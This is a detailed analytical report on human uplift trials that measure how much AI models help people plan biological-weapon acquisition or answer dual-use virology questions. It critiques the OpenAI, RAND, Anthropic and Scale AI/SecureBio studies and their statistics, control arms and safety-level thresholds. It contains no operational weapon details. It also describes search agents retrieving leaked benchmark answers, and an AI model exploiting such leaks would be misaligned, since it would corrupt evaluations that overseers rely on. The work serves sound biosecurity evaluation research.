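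OpenAI's scores make it harder to interpret the claim that step-by-step methods were a quick search away. On every task except the first, which was about choosing an agent, very few people in either arm scored 9 or 10 for accuracy. If the methods were that easy to find, participants who didn't write down a full set of correct steps may have found the papers and misunderstood them, found the wrong papers, or stopped once they had an answer that looked good enough. On completeness, OpenAI raised the possibility that people working from the web do not always write down every relevant detail they find, even when they recognise its importance, whereas language models tend to produce long, detailed answers. If so, some of the measured uplift would come from differences in how much detail was written down.

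### The dispute over significance

OpenAI summarised its result as "at most a mild uplift" that was too small to be conclusive. In a footnote, it added that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, centred a widely read critique on this footnote.

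The disagreement is about the Bonferroni correction. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of a useless model will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to reach 0.005. OpenAI's study has five tasks and two groups, which makes ten comparisons for accuracy alone.

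The correction makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a moderate effect. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test would detect it slightly more than half the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about one time in five at 0.005.

Marcus argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many relationships without a clear hypothesis. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and should have answered it with one test. He also pointed out that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect, and that a larger sample would probably have removed any doubt about significance.

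Marcus is right that one test of overall accuracy would have suited the question better than a separate test for every task. But such a test is most convincing when researchers choose it before seeing the data, and OpenAI does not report having done so. A team that chooses its main test afterwards can pick one that happened to give a significant result, which the correction for multiple tests is meant to prevent. The footnote also omits the p-value and does not specify whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or both. The footnote is a reason to repeat the study with one test chosen in advance, which Marcus also recommended.

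Some of his other calculations are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and Marcus compared this to five coins all coming up tails, which happens once in 32 tries. But each arm's 25 people did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the AI arm happened to get slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

Marcus also noted that on one task, formulation, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 expert controls. The risk ratio is 4 and the odds ratio is about 4.6, but only five people reached the threshold. If those five had been split between the arms by chance, the AI arm would have received four or more of them about 17 per cent of the time. This comparison is also just one of ten combinations of task and group. The one successful control also matters, because that person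 reached the threshold with only the internet and their own knowledge.

OpenAI anticipated part of the criticism. It wrote that statistical methods usually aim to limit false positives, whereas missing a real danger could be much worse, and it interpreted its results as a sign that research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Neither OpenAI nor its critics thought the result had shown GPT-4 to be harmless, but they disagreed about how strongly it suggested a danger.

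Many readers took it as reassurance anyway. One newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, said that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) was more careful about the limits of the two studies but still concluded that the available evidence suggested no meaningful increase in risk over the internet alone. The same review shows that Gryphon Scientific was involved in both studies, which is a reason not to count them as independent confirmations. Gryphon provided RAND with participants and two of the eight experts who scored plans, and it wrote the tasks and marking schemes for OpenAI. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that neither study was conclusive.

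To show that search is about as good as a model, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. RAND's interval extends to an improvement of 0.8 points, so the exercise could not have passed with a margin of half a point. People still mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that found no statistically significant difference between Beam and another model, Kimi K3, yet it concludes that neither gives novices material uplift. Finding no clear difference between two models can't establish how much either one adds to the web.

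### What a route-level log could have settled

A route-level log would have recorded which sources each participant used to reach each critical step, and in what order. Both reports make claims about what people can find online, and such a log could have tested those claims. It would not have settled the argument between OpenAI and Marcus, which was about sample size and the choice of statistical test, and RAND would still have had only four control cells.

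The first thing to check in RAND's study is whether the internet-only cells found the academic literature that apparently helped the highest-scoring cell so much. If they read the same papers and still wrote weaker plans, they probably had trouble interpreting them. If they never found the papers, the model may have helped the highest-scoring cell search, even if its members credited their reading. One cell's chat logs can't distinguish these possibilities without a record of what the controls read.

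RAND could also have checked its claim that the information in each "unfortunate output" was readily available by comparing the output with the pages the control cells opened. The logs would have supported the claim if three of the four cells had found equivalent information within a few hours. The claim would have been hard to defend if none had found it in seven weeks, even though the information was online.

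OpenAI could have used records it already had to learn more about why controls missed steps. Its marking schemes divided each task into key steps, so for each step a control missed, analysts could have checked whether that person had opened a page containing it. Controls who never opened such a page had trouble searching. Those who opened one and still got the step wrong probably had trouble understanding it, and those who copied the right detail into their notes but left it out of their answer had trouble writing up. Any of these problems could have caused the 0.88-point difference among experts.

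The same records could have tested whether step-by-step methods were quick to find online. The test would measure, for each task, the share of the 50 controls who opened a page with a usable method and the minutes they took to reach it. Students and experts would need separate figures, because a biologist who finds the right paper in five minutes may have known which laboratory to look for.

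## Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials and the 2023-level web

Anthropic ran trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and in 2025 it reported much larger differences between the AI and control arms than RAND or OpenAI had. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts these results with RAND's and notes that models had improved substantially since late 2023. That improvement probably explains much of the gap, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's control cells could spend up to 240 hours on a plan, far longer than Anthropic's controls had. Anthropic's AI arm also used models without safeguards, while several of RAND's cells lost time to refusals.

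Anthropic divided the AI arm's score by the control arm's and considered the resulting ratios when deciding how strongly to protect each model. An error in the control score could therefore affect that decision.

### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report on testing published with the model, describes two trials, one with people supplied by the contractor Sepal and one with Anthropic employees. Participants had 12 hours across two days to write a full acquisition plan. Controls had "basic internet resources", and the AI arm also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

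Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with participants from Sepal and another contractor, Mercor. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 for up to two days. Participants in the AI arms could use Claude's Research tools as well as its ordinary chat. Both models were compared with the same control group. Neither card mentions random assignment or whether the graders knew who had used a model.

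| Model | Participants | Control score | AI-arm score | Reported ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

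The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report. The cards' text gives no uncertainty for the ratios and doesn't define the ± figures. The calculation assumes that these figures are standard deviations, which measure how much individuals varied, and that each arm had nine people, though the Claude 3.7 card doesn't give the size of its arms. If the ± figures are instead 95 per cent margins of error on the averages, the intervals widen to 1.5 to 4.3 for Opus 4 and 1.0 to 2.9 for Sonnet 4. On either reading, luck is unlikely to explain all of Opus 4's advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

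These are also ratios of marks, so the 2.53 means that people with Opus 4 earned about two and a half times as many marks, not that they were two and a half times as likely to obtain a weapon. A plan can earn half the marks and still be unworkable, and every participant in the Claude 4 trial made at least one critical failure. If success means a plan without critical failures, nobody in any arm succeeded and the ratio of success rates is undefined.

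### What "2023 level" excludes

Anthropic limited the control group to "2023 level online resources", a phrase quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, because the web had changed. By 2025, search engines were adding AI features and more web pages contained AI-written text, so control participants could get help from a model without opening a chatbot.

The cards use the year slightly differently. They measure success against "what could be achieved using tools available in 2023", and in the later card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic notes that it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy that year. The policy sets out the protections Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable, and on this account 2023 is the starting point for measuring added risk. Taken literally, the tools available in 2023 include GPT-4 and the other chatbots that Soice and colleagues' students used that year, but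 nothing in the cards suggests that controls had a chatbot. Controls with a 2023 chatbot might well score higher, and the ratio would then measure progress since 2023 instead of the benefit of having any model at all.

Researchers can only approximate the web as it was in 2023. They could block chatbots and use a search engine with its AI features switched off. They could also filter results by date, but site owners often update old pages without changing the date, and a filter would hide useful human-written pages published since. Archived copies avoid the dating problem, but archives have gaps and are hard to search. STREAM suggests keeping control participants away from certain search engines and websites, and giving participants devices with monitoring tools. It also recommends reporting the measures taken to prevent breaches and any notable breaches.

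The descriptions of the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 models and Opus 4.5 mention no checks of this kind, such as blocked sites, supervision or search logs. They also don't list the sources that controls used. The descriptions of both 2025 acquisition trials say participants could use any software tools, but don't explain what this meant for controls.

The control arm could easily have been contaminated. The twelve hours of work were spread over two days, so a control participant could have asked a chatbot about the problem at home overnight. STREAM warns about this kind of after-hours use, and about participants who know each other sharing information. Anthropic's employees presumably knew each other and had easy access to Claude. The low control scores are some evidence that cheating was not widespread, at least with a model as helpful as the one in the AI arm. But one or two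 participants could still have had help, which would be enough to affect the results in arms this small.

### One participant's effect on the ratio

Using the rounded scores, Opus 4's ratio was 63/25, or 2.52. If the AI-arm scores stay the same and only the control score changes, the ratios become:

| Control score | Ratio for Opus 4 | Ratio for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| 22.5% | 2.80 | 1.87 |
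| 25% | 2.52 | 1.68 |
| 27.5% | 2.29 | 1.53 |
| 30% | 2.10 | 1.40 |

The ratio is more sensitive to the control score than to the AI-arm score. If *m*₁ is the AI arm's average and *m*₀ the control average, one extra point for the AI arm adds 1/*m*₀ to the ratio, which is 0.04 here. One extra point for the controls subtracts about *m*₁/*m*₀², or 0.10. An error in the control score therefore changes the ratio about two and a half times as much as an equal error in the AI-arm score, and this imbalance grows with the ratio.

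Suppose one of nine controls secretly used a model and scored 63 instead of 25. The control average would rise by 38/9, or 4.2 points, and Opus 4's ratio would fall to 2.16. The ratio would fall by the same amount if that person had scored 63 without a model by finding an excellent set of papers. In the first case, contamination hides some of the uplift. In the second, the lower ratio is correct because finding good papers is part of the counterfactual baseline. A resource log could help tell the two cases apart.

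A change in the control arm could just as easily have raised Opus 4's ratio to 2.8, which was one of Anthropic's thresholds. The control average would have had to fall by 2.5 points, which in an arm of nine is equivalent to one person scoring 22.5 points lower. If the ± figures are standard deviations, individual control scores varied by 13 points, so replacing one fairly strong control participant with a fairly weak one would have been enough.

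### The safety level for Claude Opus 4

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background create or obtain, and deploy, weapons capable of mass harm. These protections make the model harder to misuse or steal. Lower-risk models get the weaker ASL-2 protections.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic pre-registered an average score of 80 per cent in the AI arm as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It also used thresholds based on the ratio, as its threat analysis suggested that a ratio of 5 or more in a realistic trial would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic applied similar thresholds to the written plans to be conservative about ruling out ASL-3, although it considers such plans much weaker proxies for the real world.

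The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was impossible to reach because the controls scored 25 per cent and even a perfect AI arm would have produced a ratio of only 4. The Claude 4 card gives "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative but does not define it. If it means the difference between the two arms' scores, it was also impossible to reach. If it means the AI arm's average, it matches the earlier 80 per cent threshold, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

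Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems right, given an interval that runs from 1.7 to 3.8 or wider. The choice of rubric adds more doubt. When Deloitte updated its rubric, the reported ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from about 2.1 to 1.53, a change about twice the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. The card doesn't explain what Deloitte changed, and the 2.8 threshold did not change.

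Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 helped to keep it under ASL-2. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either ratio because it does not depend on the controls. People with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of nine. But participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version, so the true gap may have been smaller.

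According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. The ratio therefore did not trigger ASL-3. In explaining the decision on Opus 4, the report cites virus-acquisition tasks, experts' attempts to draw out dangerous help, and better use of tools, but does not name the uplift trial. It describes the decision as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allows. A clearly low ratio might have supported going back to ASL-2, but 2.53 was not low enough.

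### The control arm after Claude 4

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports no human trials. Claude Opus 4.1 was only a modest improvement on Opus 4 and already had ASL-3 protections, so Anthropic used automated tests to check that it remained well below the next level, ASL-4. ASL-4 concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, so people with basic technical training are no longer suitable participants.

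The card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) followed this change in the question. It no longer listed the acquisition-planning trial among its ASL-3 tests, and it reported a trial in which PhD-level experts had to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Anthropic kept an internet-only control arm. The text gives AI-arm scores and ratios but not the control scores, so the control scores in the table are the AI-arm scores divided by the ratios.

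| Model | Control score (calculated) | AI-arm score | Reported ratio | Average critical failures in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 31% | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 27% | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Both arms had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two days in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic attributed the higher control score in the Opus 4.5 trial to the extra time and rightly compared each AI arm with the controls from its own trial. Anthropic had pre-registered a ratio above 2 as an important signal of increasing capability, and Opus 4.5's ratio would have been about 2.4 if it had been compared with the two-day controls.

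Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the threshold ratio of 2, which it would have reached if the control average had been about half a percentage point lower. In an arm of ten, one expert scoring five points lower would have reduced the average by that much. The text gives neither the size of the arms nor an uncertainty for the ratio. Anthropic called its thresholds highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and said it was asking more virologists to comment on the trial.

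Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial", which suggests a move from reproducing known work towards original work. The next virology trial tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card, reports average scores ranging from 27 per cent for controls to 68 per cent for "agentic Mythos Preview". Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Results for earlier models therefore supplemented those from the control arm.

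Dividing 68 by 27 gives a ratio of about 2.5, a large rise from Opus 4.5's 1.97. But the top score was barely higher than Opus 4.5's 66.8 per cent, and most of the rise comes from the lower control score. The two trials may have used different tasks, time limits or rubrics, so the similar top scores don't show that the models were equally helpful. "Agentic" could also mean that the model worked without a person, in which case the ratio would not measure human uplift. The count of critical failures is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a control score. It was 4.3, below the threshold of 4.5 failures that Anthropic had set as a warning sign for Opus 4.5, though this comparison assumes that the rubric still allowed for 18 failures.

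By July 2026 Anthropic was again relying on automated evaluations for the biological results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The company says it may omit demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers such trials unlikely to change the risk assessment. It also argues that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the relevant protections are in place. This is a sensible way for a company to save effort on its own decisions, but it leaves fewer control arms for measuring what people can do with the web alone.

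### Small samples and missing details

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Some of the criticism below would apply more strongly to companies that reported nothing.

The samples were too small for the thresholds. If Opus 4's true ratio was 2.53 and individuals varied as much as the ± figures suggest, Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each arm, rather than nine, to get an interval with an upper limit of 2.8. STREAM accepts that large trials can be too expensive and that small ones are still useful, provided researchers don't overstate their conclusions. By that standard, Anthropic did fairly well with Opus 4, where it treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution. It took a greater risk when it used Sonnet 4's ratio as evidence for weaker protections, although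 other tests supported the same conclusion.

The choice of task is also open to question, because many of the practitioners the STREAM team interviewed found written plans highly dubious as a proxy for realistic threats. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot shows why a control arm might perform differently in hands-on work. Eight people attempted basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the controls, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. It took this as a hint that hands-on know-how may be less of a barrier than many people think. But the pilot was small, and the tasks were easy enough that a model had little room to improve on the internet.

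Outside critics also questioned how Anthropic gets from test results to a safety level. A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed the numerical thresholds in the card but asked why the Responsible Scaling Policy did not contain them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic's tests supported the ASL-3 decision. It found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology knowledge had become too easy for current models, which leaves more of the assessment to human trials. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

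STREAM gives the Claude 4 trial as an example of a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders cannot examine its methods. Anthropic says that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares its complete assessment with external testing partners. That sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the plans and the detailed rubric, but it doesn't explain why the cards leave out the exact size of each arm, the meaning of the ± figures and whether controls mostly used papers, videos or forums, none of which would help someone build a weapon.

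## Scale AI and SecureBio's trial of novices on biology questions

In February 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, published a trial that used test questions instead of written plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, which researchers normally use to test AI models. Novices with language models scored higher than the controls on seven of the eight.

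On the eighth task, both arms received the key scientific paper at the start, and the controls did about as well as the AI arm. This gives some evidence about whether difficulty finding the right source held controls back on the other tasks, although the team did not set out to test that.

### Two groups of novices

Ten participants came mostly from outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, switching arms between tasks. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to a task and an arm, and most did only one task.

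| Benchmark | Group | Tasks | People per task | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 10 non-scientists | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 non-scientists | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 10 non-scientists | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 10 non-scientists | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 10 non-scientists | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
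| Humanity's Last Exam | 10 non-scientists | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | 47 programmers | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 47 programmers | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |

Comparing the ten non-scientists with themselves removes differences in ability between the arms. But someone who learns about cell culture from a chatbot still knows it when they later serve as a control, which would raise the control scores and make uplift look smaller. People who are used to having a model may also try less hard without one, which would make uplift look larger. The first six benchmarks produced roughly 390 answers, all from the same ten people, so they are weak evidence of how much novices in general vary.

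Participants counted as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. One control participant on LAB-Bench described drawing on past laboratory work, so some participants may have known more than a novice would.

### What controls could use, and what the team recorded

Controls could use ordinary internet search and other sources of information, but no language models. They had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid the AI summaries in its results. This relied on people remembering to select the tab, whereas the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also used technical blocks on some resources.

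Scale's platform logged the queries that participants sent to its models. Those logs would show whether someone in the control group used the study's own tool, but not whether they opened a chatbot on a phone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such use. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores. Without a bonus, they also had little reason to search hard. The argument doesn't cover the programmers, and the paper doesn't describe anyone supervising them.

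Participants kept notes in a new document for each task. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Afterwards they wrote at least a paragraph about the task. The prompts for controls covered how they had mainly looked for information, how effective this felt, how they had combined their sources, and which roadblocks a language model might have helped them overcome. The last of these is a leading question, so it isn't surprising that controls wrote in many of the published replies that a model would have helped.

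The paper and its appendices include no log of the controls' searches or the pages they opened, and the methods describe no tool for recording them. SecureBio kept a stricter record of experts who attempted the ABC-Bench tasks without AI. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) checked for AI use with automatic screenshots from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and compared the experts' answers with model-written answers. Similar screenshots of the novice controls would have shown many of the sources they used.

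### Counting sources from written answers

The closest thing to a resource log is an analysis of participants' written responses. The team labeled the responses using a language model and automated text searches, without knowing which arm each came from. Controls named an average of 0.65 sources per response, compared with 1.12 in the AI arm. These counts leave out any source that a participant read but did not name.

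The paper reports the share of participants who received each label at least once and says these shares are based on 57 people. However, every percentage for the controls matches a whole number out of 68, and every percentage for the AI arm matches a whole number out of 77. The analysis probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark. The widely quoted finding that 89.6 per cent of AI-arm participants showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards is therefore probably based on 69 of 77 entries, and several of those entries may come from the same person.

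The analysis also labelled 22 per cent of the control units as containing a refusal by a language model, though controls were not supposed to use one. Some controls may have broken the rules, but a labelling error seems more likely. This label is not among the 21 defined in the published codebook. An automated search for phrases like "I was unable to" would find many in the notes of people struggling with virology questions.

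The direction of a difference between the arms can depend on the method of analysis. Controls consulted a formal laboratory protocol in 35 per cent of units, compared with 13 per cent in the AI arm. After adjusting for the person and the question, Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a model made participants more likely to consult one, by 40 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 74. They warn against using the raw shares to compare the arms, and the adjusted estimate is too uncertain to use instead.

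The written reflections are more useful. The team published one from a control on each benchmark, chosen at random:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, a control with no background in the subject searched through papers and articles.
- One control on World Class Biology learned more from a diagram than from anything they read, and also used a forum.
- For one ABC-Bench task, a control found web searches and software documentation ineffective and watched a whole video course to understand a basic tool.
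- A LAB-Bench control opened several links that contained nothing relevant.
- On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a control found resources that were "far too complex" to understand.

The LAB-Bench control had trouble finding useful information, while the control on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test had trouble understanding it. Eight reflections can't show how common each problem was. Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they did, because controls who said they were 100 per cent confident scored only about 35 per cent on average.

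### Low scores that stayed low

The largest gaps between the arms were on tasks where controls rarely succeeded.

| Task | Controls | AI arm | Difference | Ratio of scores | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 0.310 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA-fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 0.33 |
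| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −4.8 points | 0.9 | Not reported |

On the virology test, the controls may have done little better than chance. Participants had to pick out every correct statement in a list to get a question right. Someone guessing at random would manage this about 6 per cent of the time with four statements, and much less often with a longer list. But all-or-nothing marking does not fully explain the gap between the two arms, because the AI arm also made fewer individual errors at every checkpoint.

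The experts' scores show how much the baseline depends on who is searching. On the virology test, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They scored about four times as high as novice controls, who had up to 90 minutes. The experts may have already known many answers or been better at finding and understanding sources. On the ABC-Bench fragment task, experts scored only twice as high as the controls. Liu and colleagues think requiring a coded solution may have held the experts back, since they would normally use a dedicated design tool.

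On most benchmarks, the AI arm's scores rose during a task while the controls' scores stayed largely flat. This suggests that a little more time would not have closed the gap. If slow searching had been the main problem, more controls should have found the answer by each successive checkpoint. However, most of the written tasks lasted no more than 90 minutes, which is too short to show what a control could learn in a week. All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress, since a control who went from three mistakes to one would still have scored zero.

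Flat scores don't show whether controls failed to find a useful page or found one but didn't understand it. The team could have distinguished these cases by also recording which pages each person opened between checkpoints.

### The headline figure of 4.16

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls. The number is actually an odds ratio, as the results section makes clear when it gives the confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from approximately 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Dividing these rounded rates gives:

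17% / 5% = 3.4

The same rates give nearly the reported odds ratio:

(0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9

The remaining gap between 3.9 and 4.16 comes from rounding. Applying an odds ratio of 4.16 to a control accuracy of exactly 5 per cent gives an AI-arm accuracy of 18 per cent, about 3.6 times the control rate. If models had made novices 4.16 times as accurate, the AI arm's accuracy would have been nearly 21 per cent.

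Models made novices about three and a half times as accurate, adding roughly 12 or 13 percentage points. Holding the control rate at 5 per cent gives a confidence interval of about 2.4 to 5.3 for the ratio of accuracies. The uplift is still large, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

The error is small here because success was rare. It would be larger for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the AI arm's accuracy was four times the controls' but the odds ratio is about 6.1. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, repeats the headline without this distinction, describing the novices as roughly four times more accurate. It contrasts these results with the laboratory trial's lack of a significant benefit.

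### Handing over the key paper

Long-Form Virology was a six-part design exercise. Participants in both arms had two hours to study a published paper describing the system they would need, then up to 11 hours for the exercise. The control arm averaged 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving everyone the paper changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting a paper. In its summary of the trial, Scale Labs says only that this probably reduced the marginal benefit of a model. One control participant wrote that a model was less necessary here than on tasks that involved more information retrieval. The paper did not remove every need to search, since the same participant was stuck for about half an hour on an unfamiliar file format before learning it from the documentation.

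The explanation is plausible, but it has to account for both the lack of uplift and the unusually high control score. The team reports several other problems with this benchmark that could have affected one or both results.

The prompt for human participants left out a required section, which affected three of the ten marking criteria in the sixth part. The team marked people on the other seven. This makes it unfair to compare humans with models working alone, but both human arms had the same incomplete prompt. The missing section also can't explain why controls did better in the second, third and fifth parts.

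Refusals are a more serious possibility. When the team gave the exercise to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. Similar refusals in the AI arm would have left participants with less help than on other tasks and reduced uplift. But participants could switch between models, and the paper gives no separate refusal rate for people doing this exercise. Refusals also wouldn't explain why controls scored 0.582, since they couldn't have raised the controls' marks.

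The arms had about 15 people in total. If individual scores varied by around 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of having a model would run from about 27 points worse to 18 points better. The exercise could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the ABC-Bench fragment task showed a difference of 61 points with about the same number of people, so the small sample alone does not explain why Long-Form Virology showed no comparable effect.

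The marking system probably explains some of the high control score. Long-Form Virology gave partial marks, so a score of 0.582 does not mean that people got 58 per cent of the questions fully right. The fragment task is a better comparison because Liu and colleagues describe ABC-Bench as giving partial credit too, and its participants came from the same group of programmers. Without a key paper, controls scored only 0.167 on that task. This is consistent with the authors' explanation, although the tasks also differed in subject, length and difficulty.

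Contamination could also have raised the controls' scores. There is no evidence that it did on Long-Form Virology in particular, but it is hard to rule out without a browsing log or a description of the supervision.

Giving people the paper is the best single explanation because it can account for both the high control score and the absence of a clear benefit from the models. It doesn't explain why the AI arm did significantly better in the fourth part while controls were ahead in three others, or why the AI arm's performance declined slightly over time. The models may have been useful for some parts and distracting for others, which the overall average would hide.

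A direct test would randomly assign people to one of four conditions: the web alone, the web and the paper, the web and a model, or all three. If finding the paper is the main obstacle, providing it should help the controls much more than it helps people with a model. If individual scores vary by 20 points and providing the paper reduces uplift by 30 points, researchers would need about 15 people in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. They could then use search logs from the web-only group to see how many people found the paper themselves and how long it took.

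The team ran part of this comparison with models alone. The models weren't given the paper, but they consistently found and cited the right literature using web tools, so a capable searcher could find it online. It is unknown how often a novice in the control arm would have found it.

### Answers posted online

A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full on the web. Zhang and colleagues therefore ended data collection for Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more answers on other benchmarks. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. They say they are confident that participants complied. They don't report how many people found the questions, which arm they were in, or whether their scores changed afterwards.

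AI systems have the same problem when they search the web during a test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Search-Time Data Contamination* before the novice trial came out, and two of them worked on both projects. On three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, search agents found copies of the test with its answers for about 3 per cent of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell once the researchers blocked Hugging Face, the site hosting the copies. The team published its complete experiment logs, so other researchers could check what the agents had found.

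Leaked answers would make uplift look smaller if they raised the control arm's scores, and larger if they raised the AI arm's. The second risk deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Participants in the AI arm used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web itself, on 37.5 per cent of tasks. Deep Research could read leaked answers and use them in its report even if the participant obeyed the instruction not to look at them.

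*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, an older medical benchmark. Many websites have copied MedQA, so the rate for Humanity's Last Exam was probably much lower. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks raised another agent's performance on that exam's biology and chemistry questions by up to 4 per cent.

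Leaks could affect one of the trial's smaller claims. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models working together were especially effective on this kind of question. But the gap is about one question in 18, and an answer found online could easily account for it.

Leaked answers are much less likely to have affected the main results. The researchers running the sessions had no access to the answers for the Virology Capabilities Test or the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, because only the LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam answers were public. A few leaked answers would also be too few to explain gaps of 23 and 31 percentage points.

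Researchers still need to distinguish answer keys from useful sources. Wang and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent finds the article a question was based on, because the benchmark is supposed to test reasoning. In an uplift trial, finding that article should count toward the baseline, because a real novice could find it too. But one would not find a web page with the correct option marked, so researchers would need to know which page a control participant opened before deciding whether to count the answer.

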